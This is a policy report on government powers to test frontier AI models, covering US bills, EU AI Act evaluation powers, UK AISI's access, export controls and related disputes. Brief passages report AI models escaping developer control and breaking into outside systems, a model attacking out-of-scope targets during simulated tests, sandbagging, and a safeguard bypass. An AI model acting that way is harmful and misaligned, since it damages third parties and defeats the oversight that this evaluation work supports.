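| Framework under Order 14409 | Federal agencies that the order does not name | Cyber | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No legal penalty |
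| White House accord | An external auditor hired by the company | Cyber, biological and chemical | None set | No legal penalty |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | NSA | Cyber, biological, chemical and radiological | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | It could not lawfully release the model |

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would rely on private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which draws on Politico and Reuters, reports that developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

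Under the draft, a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The draft would also forbid all other federal departments and agencies to suspend a model. Anthropic lost the use of its best models for nearly three weeks in June, so it has an evident interest in that provision. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

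In September, senators were debating whether a broader package should let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to an aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators' draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. A duty to provide proof is lighter than compelled access because a company could submit documents without sharing its model.

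Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents. The testers would include government and independent experts, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The framework is an outline for legislation, and senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive bill.

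By mid-October, Congress had passed no federal AI law, and in mid-November the American AI Security Act was still in House committees. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

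## What can the European Union demand?

The European Union already has the power that Congress is debating. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order developers of general-purpose AI models to give it access to their models for testing, and to fine those that refuse. By early December, the Commission had sent developers many questions but had not announced such an order.

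The EU AI Act's duties for these developers began a year earlier, in August 2025. A developer must tell the Commission when it knows it is building one of the most advanced models. It must also assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm from cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Commission could not enforce these duties during the first year, so its AI Office held technical compliance dialogues with developers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, these talks remain the office's "first tool of choice", and it can use the new powers when talks aren't enough.

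### From a question to a test

The Commission normally starts by requesting information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer for the technical documents the act already requires, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

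If the answers don't establish whether the developer complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after the scientific panel issues a formal warning, called a qualified alert. This kind of evaluation doesn't require an earlier information request, so in an emergency the Commission could ask for the model straight away. The office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before evaluating a model, but it doesn't need the board's consent.

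Before asking for access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The developer can use it to suggest a less intrusive test, but the office can skip the dialogue. The Commission can request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

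Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and the article does not require an evaluation first. A developer can end the matter earlier by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

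The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the developer and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

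None of these four articles lets officials enter a developer's offices and take the model. A developer could in theory refuse and pay the fine, though it would also risk losing the European market.

### What the Commission means by access

The term "source code" poorly describes what a tester of AI models needs, because most of what a model can do depends on its weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. It took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers it implements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Developers had some warning, since the draft already covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, as MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported.

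The regulation lists several forms of access, which differ in their uses and their dangers:

| Form of access | What evaluators could do with it | What the developer could lose |
|---|---|---|
| API | Send prompts and count failures | Little that customers can't already get, unless the safeguards are off |
| Source code | Check how the model's software and filters fit together | Know-how about design and training |
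| Inspecting and changing the model's state as it runs | Look for sandbagging, or suppress refusals | Details of the architecture |
| Weights | Retrain the model freely | The whole model, if someone copies them |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check how well the developer contains and guards the model | A guide to its defences |

The Commission may ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more. This goes beyond the deepest level of access that Charnock and colleagues proposed, which doesn't require a developer to hand over its weights. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components and conditions.

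The decision can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, and the developer must remove any constraint that would seriously impede the test. These rules partly address the worry that a company forced to give access will supply only what the statute lists, but they can't make its engineers volunteer the kind of advice that CAISI and UK AISI received.

Developers may object most to a rule on logs. The Commission can make a developer switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the test require. There are good reasons for this, since a developer that could read the prompts might train its model to pass, and some prompts could reveal what officials know about a weapon. But a developer would also use logs to notice an evaluator copying data, and Charnock and colleagues recommend them as a safeguard. The regulation doesn't require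 the Commission to keep its own log instead.

The regulation contains few general security requirements, even though it covers model weights. Developers must send documents and source code digitally, with an electronic signature that the Commission can verify. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must check whether they have security protocols, and it can dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets. But the regulation sets no minimum standard comparable to RAND's security levels. Article 78 of the act requires adequate cybersecurity, which leaves much to the Commission's judgement.

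### Who the independent experts are

The Commission can choose its experts through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. To judge their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and review their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must also declare their interests.

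These are factors to weigh, not automatic bars, probably by design. Many people who can test frontier models learned how by working with developers. Irregular, for example, built test environments for Anthropic. A strict ban would exclude much of that experience, but a lenient reading could give one developer's contractor access to a rival's model. The developer under evaluation can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

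The experts must keep what they learn secret, and they must stay independent during their appointment. The regulation does not stop them from joining a competitor afterwards.

The regulation is stricter about people who might see the secrets later. If the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine, the accused developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can generally read the whole file without redactions, including any documents from other developers. The Commission can withhold a document from them only in exceptional cases. These advisers must promise not to pass anything on and must tell the Commission if they take a job with the accused company or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation.

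During the case, a developer also has to mark which passages are confidential. If it misses a deadline for doing so, the Commission may treat them as not confidential.

### Evaluators chosen by the developer

Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how to comply with the act. Signatories promise to have independent experts test their most advanced models, which gives outside evaluators another route to access. The developer selects these experts, so the code doesn't itself give public bodies access.

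The code requires "adequate" access, in the words of a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The examples extend well into white-box access and include internal states, gradients, the scores behind token probabilities, reasoning traces and the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. But a developer could offer much less and argue that it was adequate, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed specific levels of access.

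The code gives a figure of 20 business days, or four weeks, for testing. UK AISI and Apollo Research had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, when the code existed but the Commission could not yet enforce the act. Anthropic may not have been using those tests to meet the code, but they suggest that testing time in ordinary practice was far below the code's figure.

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions to the promise of outside testing. Under one, a developer can skip the testing by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply. This saves effort on minor updates. However, the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, and models with similar scores can behave differently once they have tools and an internet connection.

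A developer is also excused if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. This exception makes sense because good evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers some reason to offer terms that good evaluators will turn down. The AI Office would have to decide whether a developer had genuinely searched for one.

Developers that haven't signed the code must show in some other way that they comply with the act. When the Commission sets a fine for a signatory, it must take into account the signatory's commitments under the code.

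### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, since he is a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose AI models.

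In some of the requests, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. So the office asked most of the companies it contacted that month about copyright and transparency, not about dangerous capabilities.

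The Commission's tone hardened after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

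On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents as the act requires. But she admitted that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

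KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the replies arrived on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

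### Does the act reach a model before release?

The incidents have exposed a dispute over whether the act applies to models that are still being tested, which matters for every evaluation. The act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore doubt whether the act covers these incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

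If the exemption is as broad as the sceptics think, the Commission may be unable to compel access to a model that its developer is still testing in-house, even though it would have strong powers over models that customers already use. CAISI has no legal powers, but it has tested unreleased models for years because developers agreed to it.

Other parts of the law suggest that it also applies before a model is released. Developers must notify the Commission while they are still building an advanced model. They must also assess the risks that arise from developing it, and Bloomberg's sources said that the break-ins could count as a failure to do so. The implementing regulation lets the Commission stop a model from going on the market as an emergency measure, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the act. But a power to stop a release doesn't necessarily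 include a power to test the model beforehand, and no court has ruled on either power.

### Is compelled access a danger to trade secrets?

Developers have long argued that outsiders can audit a model without looking inside it, which is true for some questions but not others. Their concern about secrecy is more persuasive, because a developer that distrusts the Commission's security must still give it access to the model or face a fine, whereas one that distrusts CAISI's security can stop cooperating.

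Defenders of the act can reply that its wording limits every request. The Commission may ask only for information necessary to check compliance, the access must fit the purpose of the evaluation, and Article 78 further limits what officials may collect and disclose. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can write a working exploit has no obvious need for the model's training code.

This reply is legally sound, but the Commission decides first what is necessary. A developer can ask the EU's courts to annul an order, but under the EU treaties the order stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it. Evaluators might therefore read the code before the court rules on whether they needed it.

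How much a developer risks also depends on where the test takes place. If evaluators read the code and examine the model's internal states on the developer's own servers, they do not need to copy either. The regulation allows the Commission to specify that arrangement, and a sensible developer would propose it during the structured dialogue. The Commission would find it much harder to justify demanding a copy of the weights, since its machines may be less secure than the developer's.

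### Is the AI Office ready?

In September 2026 the Commission told reporters that it was still working on its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and was in close contact with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays the German technology site Heise. Until those environments are ready, the office would be reckless to take custody of weights, but it can test through an API or on a developer's servers, which is enough for most questions about dangerous capabilities.

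The Commission says the office has the structures and skills it needs to use its powers. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. But under the rules published on EUR-Lex, panel members are paid for specific tasks the office requests, so they are not a standing team of testers. An evaluation of safeguards like UK AISI's work with OpenAI takes months of close attention from people who do little else.

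Campaigners doubt that the office can yet check what developers tell it. In November, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders about this. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. The signatories want stricter enforcement, so they have reason to stress the gap, but Virkkunen's admission about the press reports supports their concern.

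The office has also been slow so far. On 9 November, eleven weeks after the date Mätzler gave for the first requests, it was still analysing the replies. American agencies may have 30 days with a covered model, less than half that time. A developer could well release a successor within eleven weeks.

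## Should a foreign government get the same access?

The United Kingdom has no law that lets it demand access to a model, and the models it most wants to test belong to American companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it. UK AISI has tested these models since 2023 only because their developers agreed. In September 2026, the White House asked two of the developers to let American officials test their models first.

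### What UK AISI has been able to test

Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* (2024) that the institute couldn't access some developers' models before release, although the developers had agreed to allow it at a summit the previous November. By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

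Ministers rarely reveal which models those were. In January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their models that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. He declined to give a "running commentary", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The table therefore covers only cases that became public.

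| Model | What UK AISI got in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Access in April, with published results |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Access before their release in June |
| GPT-6 Astra | Access before its release in September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No access as of September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tests under way in October |

The evaluation of Mythos Preview shows what a foreign evaluator can add. Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, British ministers were drawing on their own government's measurements to warn business leaders about the model.

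Its results on GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September, covered the model's conduct as well as its skill. OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for the test, which was entirely simulated. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on (a supply-chain attack). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

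A customer with the filters on would face a lower risk than these figures suggest. Still, a developer has little reason to publish such a result about its flagship model, and the American framework under Executive Order 14409 doesn't require anyone to. Britain's publication of results partly fills that gap, but it depends on developers continuing to cooperate with an institute that sometimes embarrasses them.

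Neither evaluation shows that British testers found something their American colleagues missed. The case for a second evaluator rests on independence, public evidence and the British institute's budget, which is several times CAISI's.

### The American-first request

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had reviewed them (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official later confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

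The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports a senior official's explanation that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. "Because they're American companies," the official said, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

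That last claim is hard to check. UK AISI had early access to Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Astra, but American officials may have seen each of them first.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to add more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's story. The company declined to comment on the request.

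OpenAI also declined to comment. UK AISI had already tested Astra, so the request did not prevent that test, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether it agreed to the new order of testing for later models. In a letter to MPs, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, cited the Astra test as evidence that its relationships with developers were still working.

The restriction didn't last long, at least in its original form. On 12 October, Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said Britain had worked with the US government and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release.

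NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carries Bloomberg's report, calls this a reversal of American policy. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a gathering of developers and ministers hosted by King Charles. These accounts don't establish whether Washington dropped the requirement or only agreed to finish its own reviews sooner.

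Narayan did not name all the models either, so the public can't tell whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Asked how long the access would last, he said that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" about permanence, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### What other governments got

Governments without an institute like Britain's had less to offer Anthropic in return for access. In India, the company discussed sharing Mythos Preview with a handful of organisations but had not done so by mid-June, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*.

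The European Commission was also in a weak position when the model appeared in April, because it could not order developers to provide access until August. Even then, a model that only selected partners can use might not count as being on the European market, which would make the Commission's powers harder to apply.

Anthropic later extended its programme abroad. This lets foreign banks and software companies look for flaws in their own systems, but it does not let their governments evaluate the model.

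By July, Anthropic and OpenAI also needed the US government to approve which partners could use their cyber models, according to CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official told CNBC that participation was voluntary and that the government does not approve AI releases. If the sources are right, a foreign government seeking access must persuade both the developer and the US government. The restriction on Mythos 5.1 applied to every organisation outside the United States, so at the time it excluded the AI Office and European governments as well as UK AISI.

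### Export rules

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could order a company to shut out foreign users as well as ask it to. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, wherever they were. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and its wording would also have covered British government testers. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

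The order gave no specific reason, according to Reuters' report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). Anthropic believed officials were worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without a bypass.

David Sacks gave a different account in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. He said the administration had acted "reluctantly", after Anthropic's chief executive was less than cooperative about fixing the problem. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department had lifted the controls by 1 July and had still not given an explanation. Later that month, UK AISI ran Mythos 5 in the exercise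 that reached live systems.

Ordinary export rules are less drastic, but they can apply to an evaluation even when nothing crosses a border. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, letting a foreign national in the United States read controlled technology or source code on a screen, or explaining it to them aloud, is a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a British evaluator visited San Francisco and read the code of a developer's filters, the developer would have to treat this as an export to Britain.

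Whether the developer would need an export licence depends on the type of technology and the destination. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with an exception for organisations based in the UK and other close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply. But the Commerce Department can also require a licence from an individual company by notifying it directly, so a foreign evaluator's access could still be restricted without a general rule.

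Export rules used to pose less risk for evaluators who only send prompts. The department had traditionally held that a foreign customer who uses software on an American server doesn't receive an export, because the software never leaves the server. But the June order also covered use of the models. The National Law Review warned companies that an internal tool could breach such an order by passing a foreign employee's request to the model through an API.

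A secure interface that keeps the weights in California therefore removes most of the danger of theft but not this legal obstacle. If the European Commission demanded access, a developer under an order like the one in June would risk an EU fine by refusing and criminal penalties at home by complying. It might find it easiest to withdraw the model from Europe.

### Classified tests

Classification restricts what governments can tell each other about a test more than it restricts access to the model. Under Executive Order 13526, which sets the American rules, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a model a company built for itself normally can't be classified. The classified information is the threshold for covered models, test questions based on secret research, and some of the results.

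So a British evaluator might have full use of a model but be unable to see what American evaluators learned from it, unless US officials approved releasing their findings to Britain. The two countries exchange a great deal of intelligence, so channels for sharing the findings exist. But findings shared that way usually have to stay secret, which would prevent UK AISI from publishing them or discussing them freely with the developer.

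Nuclear weapons are a special case because US law treats information about their design as secret even if a private company produced it. A 1958 agreement lets the United States share some of this information with Britain.

### The Huawei precedent

Britain has inspected a foreign company's secrets before, under much closer supervision. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to reassure the British government about the equipment phone companies were installing. Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff, but they were British and held high-level government security clearance, so they could both examine the company's source code and discuss threats with British intelligence.

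Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government created an oversight board in response the following year. A senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy, and its members included people from government and the phone companies. Each year, auditors checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, and the board published a report.

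In 2018 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment, partly because the centre could not show that the source code it had inspected matched the software running in British networks. A build process turns source code into a binary, the file that the equipment executes. To check that the two match, an inspector rebuilds the binary from the source and compares it with the installed one. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this to work reliably. The next year the board reported that the problem remained.

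The inspections were still useful because they uncovered serious weaknesses in Huawei's engineering. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had planted the defects.

A government that tests a frontier model faces the same gap if the developer keeps training the model after the evaluators leave. The centre's staffing, however, offers a partial answer to fears about foreign testers. A developer could host a small team that both governments had cleared, and keep its weights and documents on its own premises. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham suggested something similar in November, when he told MPs that independent experts might work inside the developers.

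The comparison with Huawei has limits. The British government had leverage because Huawei wanted to sell to British phone companies, and the Chinese government did not stop Huawei from showing its code. UK AISI, by contrast, needs the goodwill of American developers and, since September, of the White House.

The outcome was also discouraging. In 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's use of American chip technology, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for equipment built with substitutes. Britain then banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment and ordered phone companies to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

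### Who should go first?

The American official has a serious argument for giving the home government access first. A model that can find thousands of flaws is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, and giving a second government access adds accounts, staff and another network for a spy to attack. American law also gives developers less protection abroad. The Trade Secrets Act doesn't bind British officials, so a developer must rely on British law and whatever contract it signs.

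Developers might also worry about the British government's support for domestic AI firms. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the government was putting £500 million directly into UK AI firms and £1.1 billion into an AI hardware plan, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There is no public evidence that UK AISI has passed anything to those firms, but the contract should prohibit it.

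The argument is weaker on timing. A head start is useful only if American organisations use it to fix their systems, and many take longer than the 30 days that officials may have with a covered model. Narayan said that a central monitoring service in Britain had cut the time government bodies took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight; at the old speed, a month would not have been enough. A head start that lasted until American systems were secure could go on indefinitely, and British hospitals, which run much of the same software, could remain vulnerable in the meantime.

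Testing one after the other also takes longer. If American officials use their full 30 days and British evaluators then need four weeks, the developer must either wait nearly two months or give the second team less time. In 2024 the two institutes avoided this by testing an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before release. Each ran its own tests, and they published a joint report.

A made-up example shows what a second team adds. Suppose that each government's team has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw and a 1% chance of causing a serious leak. If the teams work independently, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is

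1 − 0.4ⁿ

for *n* teams. Two teams would find it 84% of the time, three 94% and four 97%. The chance of a leak would rise by about one percentage point with each team. Real teams share methods and therefore miss some of the same flaws, so the true gains would be smaller. But the first extra team adds much more than the fourth, which favours access for a few skilled evaluators over access for every ally that asks.

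Other allies could still benefit from shared methods and findings. UK AISI coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the EU, Canada and Kenya (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 30 November, Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The offer will be most useful if the institute can share its findings, which depends on developers' confidentiality terms and on the US government.

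### Would a British law help?

Several British bodies think UK AISI should not have to depend on developers' goodwill for access to models. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants a separate regulator to hold the new powers and UK AISI to supply the technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

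The government has not committed itself on whether to require testing by law. Narayan defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out a legal requirement, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

A duty to provide access would help if a developer simply preferred not to be tested, but much less if the US government blocked access. Although Parliament could forbid the sale of an untested model in Britain, it could not make an American company break an American export order. MLex reported that the Commons science committee had already concluded from the June restrictions that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology.

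## Does government access favour some companies over others?

Access can favour some companies, because the government that tests competing models also buys them, restricts them and helps decide which organisations use them first. No evaluator is publicly known to have passed one developer's know-how to another. But the government's other roles have visibly affected companies commercially, mostly Anthropic.

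### What evaluators remember

An evaluator can pass one developer's know-how to another through a well-meant question, such as why a biology filter doesn't screen for something that a rival's filter does. Evaluators may also leave to join a rival, since few people have their skills and developers can usually pay more than a government.

Companies that plan to merge face a similar problem. They need to compare prices and contracts before the deal closes, but until then antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other. They often appoint a clean team, a small group with no part in either company's commercial decisions. Its members study both companies' figures and pass on only conclusions that don't reveal the details.

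An evaluation agency could borrow the idea by assigning a separate team to each developer, with its own document store. Another group would write tests for all the teams without seeing any developer's documents. When one team found a new attack, this group could remove anything that could identify the developer and give the attack to the other teams to try. The agency would still learn whether a fault in one model also exists in the others.

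Clean teams are expensive for a small agency. Assigning six separate testers to each of five developers would take 30 specialists. At an assumed $250,000 each per year in pay and overheads, they would cost $7.5 million a year, three quarters of CAISI's budget. The agency could spend less by separating only the people who read training methods and filter designs, since testers who only send prompts learn few of a developer's secrets.

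Recusal, or stepping aside from particular cases, deals with loyalties that evaluators already have. US law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Ethics rules can also keep them off cases involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency permits it.

The law does much less to restrict where evaluators work next. It limits how former officials may lobby the government, but generally lets them take a job with a company they tested or with its competitor. Trade secret law still forbids them to use what they learned, though doing so at a competitor would rarely leave evidence. A cooling-off rule would keep them out of related technical work at other developers for, say, six months. The field moves fast enough that the secrets would lose much of their value in that time,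 but an agency might have to pay people during the wait or struggle to recruit them.

### CAISI's four-day director

The best-known conflict-of-interest case at CAISI involved its director's past employer. In April 2026, the administration pushed out Collin Burns four days after he started as director. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, he had moved across the country and given up equity in Anthropic to take the job. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

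A director with recent ties to a developer poses a problem. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had testing agreements with CAISI that April, so if Burns had recused himself from both, he would have had little testing to direct. But a deputy could have handled both companies' testing for a year, and Burns had already given up his Anthropic equity. The reported objection concerned only Anthropic, not OpenAI, which suggests that officials cared more about their quarrel with Anthropic than about conflicts of interest in general.

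Burns's successor, Chris Fall, was a former Energy Department official. He resigned after three months, and the administration did not explain why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence. A developer that has fallen out with the White House now has more reason to wonder whether officials there will read its evaluation.

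### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the government began over a contract, not an evaluation. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

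On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. The Pentagon based its formal designations on two different laws, and two courts have reached opposite results.

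| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts |

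Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the whole written justification was a four-page memorandum. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It was also talking to Anthropic about using Mythos in several sensitive settings, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

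The appeals court in Washington did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law doesn't require hostile intent. The majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even though the company can't alter the model once the Pentagon has it. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

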